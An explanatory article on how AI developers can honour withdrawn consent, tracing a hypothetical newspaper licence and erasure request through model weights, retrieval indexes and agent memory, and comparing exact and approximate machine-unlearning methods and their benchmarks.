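# Withdrawn consent and AI systems: removing data from weights, retrieval indexes and agent memory

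## What withdrawing consent asks of an AI system

AI systems such as chatbots and research assistants depend on text that other people wrote. Developers collect books, news reports, forum posts and personal web pages, sometimes under a licence and often without asking anyone. Permission can end when a person changes their mind, a publisher ends a contract, or a website owner blocks the programs that copy its pages. Withdrawing consent means taking back permission after the data is already in an AI system. The source is the person, publisher or organisation that withdraws permission.

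A request to delete someone's data is easy to carry out in an ordinary database, since each record sits in a known row. The European "right to be forgotten" suited such systems. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of Google removing links from its search index when people asked. A language model holds statistical patterns across billions of numbers, so no one can simply "delete row 42", as Kolpakov puts it in *The AI right to unlearn*.

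Many AI products, though, also contain databases or similar components. A news article can end up in three places. One is the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs. Another is a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents that supplies passages to the model when it answers. The third is agent memory, the text that an AI agent (a model that works through tasks on its own, using tools such as search) stores in one session and reads in later ones. Deleting the article from the index does not change the weights.

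In a hypothetical case, a regional newspaper licenses 5,000 articles to an AI developer. One of them, a report on a planning dispute, gives a woman's home address. The developer uses all 5,000 in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It also loads them into the retrieval index of a question-answering product. A customer's research agent finds the planning report through that product and summarises it. A year later the newspaper withdraws its licence. The woman, who has never dealt with the developer, separately asks for erasure.

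### Whose permission, and for what

Consent in the everyday sense belongs to a person, and researchers can promise that person a lot in a careful consent form. For *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, the researchers delete all video and derived data containing a participant, including backups, if that participant withdraws before the dataset's release. After release, they take the recordings off the sites they control within fourteen business days, leave them out of later versions and stop using them in their own training. They warn in the form that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded.

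That project had about ten participants at one institution. A person's data is harder to find in text from the open web. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not link the personal data in its training material to particular individuals, which limits what it can find when someone makes a request. It asks people to send details such as the prompt and the response in which their data appeared. The woman in the example, whose data came from the open web, never gave consent and so has none to withdraw. She relies on a legal right to erasure, which does not depend on prior consent.

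The newspaper's permission is a contract, and a contract can cover several uses at once. *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*, from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a British body that licenses published works, is addressed to companies that train models, fine-tune them (train them further for a narrower purpose) or build retrieval applications. What happens when a licence ends depends on what the parties wrote. The *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), from the advertising trade body IAB, lists duration, scope and the effect of termination as matters to settle separately. This is useful because retrieval stops when the operator stops retrieving, but training typically happens once, as Terms.law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a lawyer's memo, points out, and the model continues to use what it learned.

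An opt-out from crawling involves no agreement. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, and a site owner can ask them to stay away through robots.txt, a plain text file on the site. Until now, an owner has had to write separate rules for each company's crawler. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one shared instruction against AI training. An Anthropic engineer who had written the specification reported that Anthropic was building support for it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Google is aiming for early 2027 and will also use the instruction to keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that cite the web. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and gives no date more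 specific than "the coming months".

An opt-out is weaker evidence of anyone's wishes than it looks, because it may be a default setting. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found that 45,837 of them, about 1.3%, opted out of AI training. On the Czech and Slovak lists, more than 70% of the opt-outs came from the default settings of web platforms and hosting firms. A site's owner may never have noticed the opt-out, and the lack of one may mean only that nobody changed the settings. A robots.txt file also covers only one site, while a work can appear on many, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that rights holders cannot opt out every instance. The newspaper could bar every crawler from its own pages without affecting a reprint elsewhere,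 and the woman has no robots.txt file to edit.

### A signal that comes after training

None of these withdrawals can by itself change a finished model, because the weights stay the same until somebody alters or replaces them. A new line in robots.txt or a letter ending a licence is an instruction to people about what to do next.

LinkedIn's support document tells users that "Opting out does not affect training that has already taken place" (quoted in Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data*, 2025). Anthropic's terms for consumer users are similar, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Once a user switches training off, Anthropic leaves their stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs it has already started. Liu compares such data to something borrowed that the borrower has since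 eaten. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes this as an asymmetry, because a person can give consent at a single moment but cannot take it back in the same way without complete retraining.

A signal that arrives years after collection can still matter a good deal if it comes before training. The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and applied it to pages that crawlers had gathered between 2013 and 2024. According to *Apertus* (2025), this removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their multilingual text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If they couldn't find a file, they treated the pages as usable.

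Asking a crawler to stop collecting content does not remove the copies it has already stored, so content owners have to request deletion separately. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, made both requests in a legal letter to Common Crawl, whose free archive of web pages many developers use to train models. It asked Common Crawl to stop scraping its members' protected content and to remove what the archive already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Even if Common Crawl fully complied, models already trained on the archive would not change.

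### One article in three stores

In pretraining, the developer's software first splits the planning report into tokens. It shows the model a stretch of them, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*: close to zero when the model expected that token, large when it did not. The software then works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. That set of responses is the gradient. It averages the gradients over a batch of texts and moves every weight a very short distance in the direction that reduces the error:

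new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here g₁ to g_B are the gradients for the *B* texts in the batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the planning report is the first text, its direct share of this step is η × g₁ / B.

The developer cannot remove the report's effect by recording that share and subtracting it later, because the software computes the next batch's gradients at weights the report has already shifted. The effect therefore passes into every later step and mixes with the effects of everything else. If the newspaper's 5,000 articles come to 4 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, they make up one token in 2.5 million, and nobody can point to the weights that hold their content. The finished model does not look the articles up. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of what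 a useful model learns is general. Models also memorise part of their training data almost exactly, and the woman's address may be in that part.

To build the retrieval index, software cuts a copy of the report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. These often overlap, so the address may appear in two of them. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The index stores each passage with its embedding and usually an identifier for the article. When a user asks about the planning dispute, the software makes an embedding of the question, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model along with the question. This does not change the model's weights, but the model can now give the address from the passage, even if training left no trace of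 it.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft technical standard, now makes this distinction. It separates "AI Training", which modifies a generative model's learned parameters, from "AI Use", which supplies a document as input to such a model when the user did not directly provide it. A publisher could allow one and refuse the other. The working group has not yet reached consensus on the draft. Under its terms, each recipient may decide whether to follow a preference, and a contract may override one.

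An agent with memory also reads retrieved passages, but it then writes its own notes from them. Suppose the customer asks for a briefing on local planning disputes. The agent searches for relevant passages and saves a short note with the main objector's address and the month of the hearing, March. Later it adds the note to a longer profile of the dispute. Both the note and the profile are derived memory, meaning summaries, facts or profile entries that an agent wrote from earlier material. In its next session the agent may read the profile without ever opening the article. The profile uses different words from the article, may not link to it, and sits in the customer's account, outside the developer's index. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a deleted record can survive in derived material, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because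 the agent's search ranks it higher. Across the 435 works they reviewed, researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving such material than to removing it.

### Four outcomes a source might want

A request to "take my data out" can mean several things, and it helps to order them by how deeply the system has to change.

The weakest outcome is *no further use*. From the date of withdrawal, the operator does not use the data for anything new, including training runs, searches and agent tasks. The operator may keep stored copies, and any model already trained on the data stays in use.

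*No disclosure in outputs* means that users no longer see the data, although the system may still hold it. The usual method is suppression, which hides the data but does not remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, describes techniques that act on the user's input, the model's internal activity or its output. Bogen and colleagues consider all such methods imperfect.

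*Deletion of stored copies* removes files and records, including backups, from the training data, the index and the agent's memory. It does not apply to the weights because they contain no separate record to delete, even when a model can reproduce a passage.

The strongest outcome is *removal of influence*, after which the system behaves as though it had never received the data. For weights, the updated model should match one trained without the data. For agent memory, removal must also cover everything the agent wrote using the data.

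| Outcome | Weights | Retrieval index | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further use | New training runs leave the data out; the finished model stays the same | Search skips the passages | The agent stops reading the article and its notes on it |
| No disclosure in outputs | Applies, through suppression | Applies, through suppression | Applies, through suppression |
| Deletion of stored copies | Applies only to the training files behind the weights | Applies to passages and embeddings | Applies to saved pages and quotations |
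| Removal of influence | Applies, and is hardest here | Largely follows from deletion | Applies to summaries, facts and profiles as well |

A stronger outcome does not guarantee the weaker ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without certain data can still produce outputs that resemble it, because the model generalises from the rest of its training data. If the woman's address also appears in a public register, a model retrained without the planning report would be free of the report's influence but might still give out her address, which is what she most wanted to prevent.

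Her request also differs from the newspaper's because it concerns a fact, wherever it appears. The newspaper can list 5,000 articles, which gives the developer a clean forget set, the exact records that a withdrawal covers. *Position* (2026), which argues against loose use of the term "machine unlearning", would reserve the term for requests like the newspaper's, where a developer can compare the result with a model retrained on the remaining data. It treats controlling what a model may reveal about somebody as a different task. Even the newspaper's list has limits, since a publisher cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of its work, as Liu observes.

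The two claims can differ greatly even when they concern the same text, such as the agent's note. The note summarizes the article in new words, so for the newspaper it is influence left over from the article. It also stores a copy of the woman's address, which deleting the article would not remove. The customer holds the note, so it would remain even if the developer cleared its own index and retrained its model.

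## Removing data from weights by retraining

The developer cannot find the planning report's effect in the weights and take it out, so researchers define removal by comparison. The retraining baseline is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the same data without the newspaper's 5,000 articles. A removal method works to the extent that it produces a model like this baseline.

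There is no single such model, though. Training software sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the texts, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The comparison is therefore between two procedures, and it concerns how often each produces a model of a given kind. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and D∖F the retain set. A(D∖F) is a model that training produces from the retain set, and U is a model that the removal method produces. The method meets the (ε, δ) standard if, for every set R of possible models,

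Pr[U in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) in R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in R] + δ

For any property a model might have, the removal method must produce models with that property about as often as retraining would. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two frequencies, and δ allows a small extra gap.

Suppose R is the set of all models that complete the woman's address correctly, and 10% of retraining runs would end in such a model. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the removal method must end in one between about 8% and 12% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker with ε = 3 and the same δ, because the multiplier is about 20 and the method could end in such a model 95% of the time and still meet the standard. When ε and δ are both zero, the frequencies match for every property and removal is exact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this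 exact match is a much stronger condition than two models agreeing on a list of test prompts.

### What goes with a removed record

How much a model loses depends on how much it owed to the record. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score for this, which subtracts one probability from another over repeated training runs:

memorisation score of x = Pr[model gets x right, trained with x] − Pr[model gets x right, trained without x]

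For example, a model might give the woman's address correctly 90% of the time if trained on the newspaper's planning report and 10% of the time otherwise, for a score of 0.80. The newspaper also reported an election result that hundreds of other outlets carried. The model gets that result right 95% of the time with the newspaper's article and 94% without it, for a score of 0.01. Removing the newspaper's articles should therefore lower accuracy on the address from 90% to 10% and barely change accuracy on the election result. Reducing accuracy on the election result to zero would move the model away from the retraining baseline.

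Removing one source may not remove a fact. Records with high scores tend to be unusual ones that a model could not have predicted from the rest of its data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A private address that appears in only one article is unusual in the same way.

Cross-influence is the same subtraction applied to a different record. It measures how much training on the planning report changes the model's answers about, for example, a later article on the appeal. If the memorisation score and the cross-influence are both near zero, removing the record leaves the model practically unchanged. If only the memorisation score is high, the model loses the record and little else. If both are high, the model also gets worse on records that nobody asked to remove.

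The percentages above are invented, and a developer would struggle to measure real ones. Measuring the score directly requires training many models with the record and many without it, which for a large model is the expense the developer hopes to avoid.

A model that has lost a fact may still answer questions about it. In the example, 90% of the baseline models fail to give the right address, and some may produce a plausible wrong one, which could be somebody else's home. *Position* treats invented answers as an expected consequence of removing evidence. A developer who wants the model to decline such questions has to train or instruct it separately to do so.

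### Untraining or unlearning

Researchers have used "machine unlearning" for all of this and for other goals, such as stopping a model from giving bomb-making instructions or imitating an artist's style. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the removal of listed records "untraining". They would use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the developer has only some examples of it, so that the model resembles one trained without any instance of it. *Position* makes nearly the same distinction but would keep "machine unlearning" for the removal of listed records and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal.

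The difference affects what counts as success. After untraining, the model in the example should still know who won the election. A model that has unlearned the election result should instead match one trained without any outlet's reports of it. The two tasks are the same only if the forget set contains every instance of what is being unlearned.

Triantafillou and colleagues reject the objection that the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" are already clear enough, because the terms don't specify whether they describe a method's input or its result. Applying a method to a few records can change nothing, remove only those records, or remove an entire concept. *Position* is more open to qualifiers, provided each comes with a stated guarantee. Neither proposal has settled usage. The September 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues still applies "unlearning" to models, retrieval stores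 and agent memory.

*Position* also draws an awkward conclusion from its definition. Suppose a company trains its own model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without those solutions would lack the improvement, then proper removal has to undo the improvement as well as stop the model from repeating the solutions. Likewise, if only the newspaper's articles taught the model how local planning appeals work, removing them properly should also remove that ability.

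Preventing users from getting the information out would mostly address the woman's harm, which comes from disclosure. Some people argue that this is all that matters, but the newspaper may object to a competitor benefiting from its reporting even if the model never quotes it.

### Drawing the forget set

Every definition so far depends on a list of the records to remove. The newspaper can list its 5,000 articles, but parts of them will also appear elsewhere in the training data. Another newspaper may have reprinted the planning report in full. A local blog quotes two paragraphs of it, a forum user paraphrases it, and the council's minutes independently give the same address.

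Software that compares text can find the reprint and probably the blog's quotation, but the paraphrase is harder to find. The council minutes are not a copy of anything, and the newspaper has no claim over them. The newspaper's withdrawal may not cover every match the software finds, because the blogger may be entitled to quote the report and has not withdrawn anything. The developer risks leaving the report's words in the training data if the forget set is too narrow, and removing material from people who never asked for that if it is too wide.

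Copies also distort the memorisation score, because it is calculated for one record at a time. Suppose the newspaper printed the address twice, in the report and in a follow-up. If either article is removed, the model still gives the address 88% of the time because it learned it from the other, and each article scores 0.02. A developer who checked the articles one by one would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both lowers the figure to 10%.

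Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to what the model learned. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of bad records failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of them. The woman's list may also be incomplete, since she knows of one article but perhaps seven pages carry her address. An exact method would remove that article's influence from the model but might not help her at all.

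### Starting again

The simplest exact method is to delete the forget set from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This needs no special preparation, and it is easy to understand why it works.

Retraining is also expensive. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens using 512 H100 chips for three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $74,000. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a model with 70 billion weights on the 10-trillion-token corpus of the earlier example would cost about 100 times as much, or $7.4 million for 3.7 million chip-hours. Leaving out the newspaper's articles removes only one token in 2.5 million, so retraining costs almost the same as the first run. The developer then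 has to repeat fine-tuning and safety testing, because the new model will differ from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with the newspaper.

Some developers can't retrain because they no longer have the full training pipeline or a good record of where the data came from. Others can collect withdrawals of consent and leave all the affected data out of the next model they were going to train anyway. This costs almost nothing extra, but the old model still contains the data for as long as it stays in service.

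### Splitting the data into shards

Retraining takes less computation if each record can influence only part of the system. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed limiting each record's influence through sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, in isolation. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. When a source withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

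Slicing shortens retraining a little more. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in stages and saves the weights before each stage. Retraining can then start from the last save before the withdrawn record was added. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, so most of the benefit comes from the shards.

How many shards will a batch of requests touch? With S shards and a record placed at random, a given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S. It escapes r requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^r. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

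S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^r)

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Scattered requests | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling one request takes far less compute than a full training run, but handling 20 requests in a system with 20 shards takes nearly two-thirds as much. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments, where the gain disappeared above about three requests per shard. If the newspaper's 5,000 articles are scattered through the data, withdrawing them means retraining every shard, so SISA saves nothing.

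If the developer instead shards by source, all of the newspaper's articles are in one shard, and its withdrawal requires retraining only that shard, or 5% of a full run if the shards are equal in size. This doesn't help with many separate withdrawals, since 20 sources placed at random would still be spread over about 13 shards. But the developer may know which sources are likely to leave and can group them together. If 20 publishers on short licences share two shards, their departures never require retraining more than those two. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a version of this for individuals, but warn that people whom models treat unfairly may be more likely to withdraw, and that grouping their data together could make predictions about them worse.

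Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster on shopping records (for 8 deletion requests) and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers (for 18), and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the correct label was missing from the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points more often. In a separate test, starting from a model already trained on other images closed most of this gap, but SISA then does not cover the data used to train that first model.

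These were image and purchase classifiers. A language model built this way would consist of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and all of them would have to run for every answer. Sharding by source would make the models even weaker, because each would see a narrow range of subjects. In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a general model further on news alone. Its average score across their tests fell from 42.4 to 32.5, and its mathematics score fell from 8.2 to 2.5.

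### Experts and adapters that come out

Shi and colleagues' own system, FlexOlmo, deals with narrow training by building on a shared general model. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. The developer first trains a model on public data and freezes it. Each data owner trains one new expert on its own data alongside a copy of the frozen model, then returns the expert and its row of the router. The developer combines the experts into one model. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router row, and no other expert was trained on the owner's data.

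FlexOlmo, which keeps data separable, averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks when trained on four sets of data, against 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used about twice the computing power. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the data separable therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points when data was the limit, but did not lower it when computing power was the limit. Removing the news expert from the full system, which used eight sets of data, made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks.

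Deleting an expert does not always remove a source's data exactly. In the version with the best scores, the developer also tunes the router after joining the experts, and each expert affects the others' router settings during that step. After a withdrawal, the developer should therefore repeat the tuning without the removed expert. Skipping the tuning lowers the score by about a point. The forget set can also be incomplete. Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to separate news from the public data, so any article it missed is in the frozen public model, and deleting the news expert does not remove it.

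The newspaper is also too small to have its own expert. Each FlexOlmo expert learned from 50 billion tokens, and the newspaper has 4 million. It would have to share an expert with thousands of other publishers, and its withdrawal would mean retraining that expert for everyone. Smaller experts would help. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced FlexOlmo's full-size experts with adapters, compact sets of weights that modify an existing block. The model shrank from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. The news adapter could be very small, but the mathematics adapter needed to be large. These scores came from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how well a tiny adapter preserves what a newspaper contributed.

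Adapters also allow exact removal of fine-tuning data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called S3T. The developer divides the fine-tuning data into slices and trains the top layer's adapter on slice 1, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. If somebody withdraws a record in slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and every later one. The first two adapters were trained without slice 3, so the model can stay in service without retraining.

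A withdrawal from slice 1 would disable everything, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With the orders 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1, losing slice 1 still leaves the last copy with three working slices. Using eight such orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining. On models with 7 to 13 billion weights, quality was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on most tests, but one 7-billion-weight model scored 43.0 on a test of truthfulness, compared with 46.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The developer has to train the extra copies before anyone has withdrawn anything, and the model gets weaker as slices are lost. The method also doesn't cover pretraining, where the newspaper's articles were used.

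In all these designs, sharing what the parts have learned improves the model but makes each part harder to remove. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) combines up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models into one. Existing merging techniques raised accuracy by passing information between the models, but this could make exact removal take too much computing power to be practical. The paper's replacement technique uses only each model's own data and a random pattern, and removal takes up to 250 times less computing power than with other merging methods. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) recommends that when an expert is removed, the developer keep an average of the shared weights that still includes that expert's contribution, unless perfect removal is necessary.

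*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a single model and steers hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove before public release. Removing them barely reduces the model's general ability. But to match the strongest editing methods, the researchers also lightly edit the remaining weights, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. The result is therefore approximate unlearning, even if the experts are removed cleanly.

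### Replaying a logged run

A developer who doesn't want to divide the model can instead record the training run in enough detail to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025) tested this in *Unlearning at Scale*. For each small group of texts, the training software logs the texts' identifiers in order, the random seed, the step size, which weight update the group contributed to and whether it was the last group in that update. The developer also saves the full training state at intervals, including the running averages used to adjust each step.

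When someone withdraws a record, the developer returns to the last state saved before that record first appeared and replays the training log from there, replacing each deleted record with a blank text that has zero weight. Everything else happens in the same order, with the same random numbers.

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that left out the same records in the same way. The results matched bit for bit on models of 160 million, about 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion weights. In the largest test, which removed a random 5% of the records, all 2,775,208,960 weights were identical. For the largest model, the log is only 0.037% of the size of one saved state, but the saved states take up a lot of storage.

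"Exact" here means that the weights match those produced by one declared version of the training history. Abdullah X also tried removing the deleted texts and closing the gaps, which moved later texts forward into different groups. This is an equally reasonable way to train without the forget set, and it gave different weights in all four tests on the smallest model. A developer therefore has to say beforehand which version counts. The developer also has to keep evidence of the procedure, because nobody can prove from the weights alone what data went into them.

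Replay gives no guarantee for a model whose developer did not keep such a log. Abdullah X used a single chip in each test, whereas large training runs use thousands, which makes the order of operations much harder to keep fixed. The tests covered further training of existing models, not their original pretraining, and each handled only one withdrawal request. The log can also be a problem, because identifiers that reveal who wrote a text are personal data, and the developer would be keeping them after a deletion request.

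Replay can also take nearly as long as the original run. In the largest test it took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original. The reason is simple arithmetic. Place k records at random in a training run that uses each text once. They cut the run into k + 1 stretches: one before the first record, one after the last and the rest in between. No stretch is special, so on average each has the same length, 1/(k + 1) of the run. Only the stretch before the first record is free of the withdrawn data, and the developer has to replay everything after it:

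share to replay = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

Removing one record requires replaying half of the training run on average. Removing 20 records requires replaying 95%, and removing the newspaper's 5,000 articles requires replaying 99.98%. In practice the shares are slightly higher, because the last saved state before the first record is usually some way before it.

Planning for withdrawals can reduce the amount of retraining needed. When Abdullah X removed 1% of the records from late in a run, the replay covered only 41% of the run. A developer could therefore train on open material first and material under short-term licences last. For an existing model trained on shuffled data without a log, full retraining is the only exact option listed here, which explains the interest in editing weights directly.

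### Limiting influence in advance

Before anyone asks for a record's removal, differentially private training has already limited how much that record can affect the model. The guarantee uses the same pair of inequalities as the removal standard, but compares training with and without any single record. The common method caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update, so that no record has a clear effect on the model.

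A request to remove one record therefore requires no change to the weights. As Triantafillou and colleagues point out, training has already met the (ε, δ) standard for that record. If the woman's address appears in only one record and ε is 0.1, the probability that the model has any given property is at most about 1.1 times what it would have been without that record, plus δ. Because the record still has a small influence, Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of removal. Eliminating that influence would require an ε of zero, which would prevent the model from learning anything. The guarantee also does not delete the stored copy of the record.

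The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records grows. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, the limit for k records is kε. With ε = 0.1, the factor for twenty records is e^2, or about 7. For the newspaper's 5,000 articles it is e^500, which is too large to be a useful limit.

The cap and noise also make the model learn less from rare material. If they hide the woman's address, they will also hide the date of the hearing if it appeared only in the planning report. Theoretical work cited by Triantafillou and colleagues suggests that some memorisation may be necessary for learning at all. Shi and colleagues leave the decision to each data owner. They gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and tried to make it produce the rest. It reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on the mathematics data. The researchers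 consider this rate acceptable for many owners, but recommend differentially private training for anyone with sensitive data.

A developer could extend the protection to the newspaper by treating everything from one source as a single record. The noise would then have to hide the influence of 5,000 articles at a time, and the model would learn less from every other source as well.

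## Editing weights without retraining

Suppose the newspaper's developer took none of these precautions and cannot afford a new $7.4 million training run. It can still try approximate unlearning, which means training the finished model a little further to make it resemble the retraining baseline. This is very cheap. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) ran the simplest method on a model with 8 billion weights in eight minutes, using one consumer graphics card. Their forget set was only 400 short questions and answers, so the newspaper's 5,000 articles would take longer, but still far less time than a full training run.

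### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the error, −log *p*, on every text the model sees. Gradient ascent raises that error on the forget set. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a text in the forget set, the software now minimises

forget loss = log p

averaged over the set. Nothing in this loss says when to stop, as Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. The value of log *p* is −0.1 when *p* is 0.9, −4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and −13.8 when *p* is one in a million, and it can go on falling forever. The pressure even grows as the text fades. For a single token, the push on the model's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is 0.1 while the model is 90% sure of the token and 0.99 once *p* has dropped to 1%. The same weights also serve other texts, and before long the model writes nonsense about everything.

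Developers therefore usually add a second term:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss can be the ordinary training error on a sample of the retain set, or a penalty for giving next-token probabilities on that sample that differ from the original model's. Either form limits the damage that forgetting does to the model's other abilities. The number λ sets the strength of this effect, and if it is too high, the model forgets nothing.

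*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the forget loss itself. In preference training, a developer normally shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each text in the forget set as a worse answer and supplies no better one. If *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, then

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

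This loss approaches zero as *p* falls, so there is a floor. The push on the weights is the push from gradient ascent multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. A β close to zero keeps the factor near 1, so the method becomes gradient ascent again, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

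Negative preference optimization (NPO) can also weaken its updates too early. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token in a 100-token passage becomes 5% less likely, the ratio of the passage's new probability to its original one, *p*/*p*₀, falls to about 0.006. With β = 1, the updates that suppress the passage are then close to zero, although the model would still write most of it. A variant called SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model and adjusts for length.

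None of these losses specifies what the model should write instead. Di Gennaro and colleagues try to address this with MASC, a method that compares each token of a forget text with the model's strongest alternatives. It trains only until the original token no longer dominates those alternatives, and stops when this is true of enough tokens, so the developer doesn't have to store and test many versions of the model. MASC matched slower methods on the usual benchmarks in a fraction of the time.

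MASC also comes with a proof that limits the probability of exact copying. If at least 16 tokens in a 20-token passage each have a probability of 0.1 or less, the probability that the model writes the whole passage word for word is at most 0.1^16. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases, and the stopping rule uses an average over the forget set. If the developer tolerates exceptions for 5% of tokens, 200,000 of the newspaper's 4 million tokens could still be more probable than their alternatives. The woman's whole address, which is perhaps ten tokens long, could be among them.

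### What TOFU and MUSE measure

To find out whether an edit worked, researchers need to compare the edited model with a baseline trained without the removed data, so they test on problems small enough to train one. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and, with an AI model's help, wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The baseline is a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

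TOFU has two main scores. *Forget quality*, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the edited model behaves like the baseline. *Model utility* combines the model's results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried was effective. Later methods did better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 when removing 1% of the authors. In the same paper's tests at 5% and 10%, models edited with rival methods mostly produced nonsense. This counts as a failure under TOFU because a model that had never read about an author would still give a sensible, if wrong, answer.

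MUSE is closer to the newspaper's case. One part uses BBC news articles, and the other uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. For the *verbatim* score, a researcher gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. The *knowledge* score measures the same kind of overlap for answers to questions about the forget set and, separately, the retain set. The *privacy leakage* score uses membership inference, a statistical test of whether given texts were in the training data.

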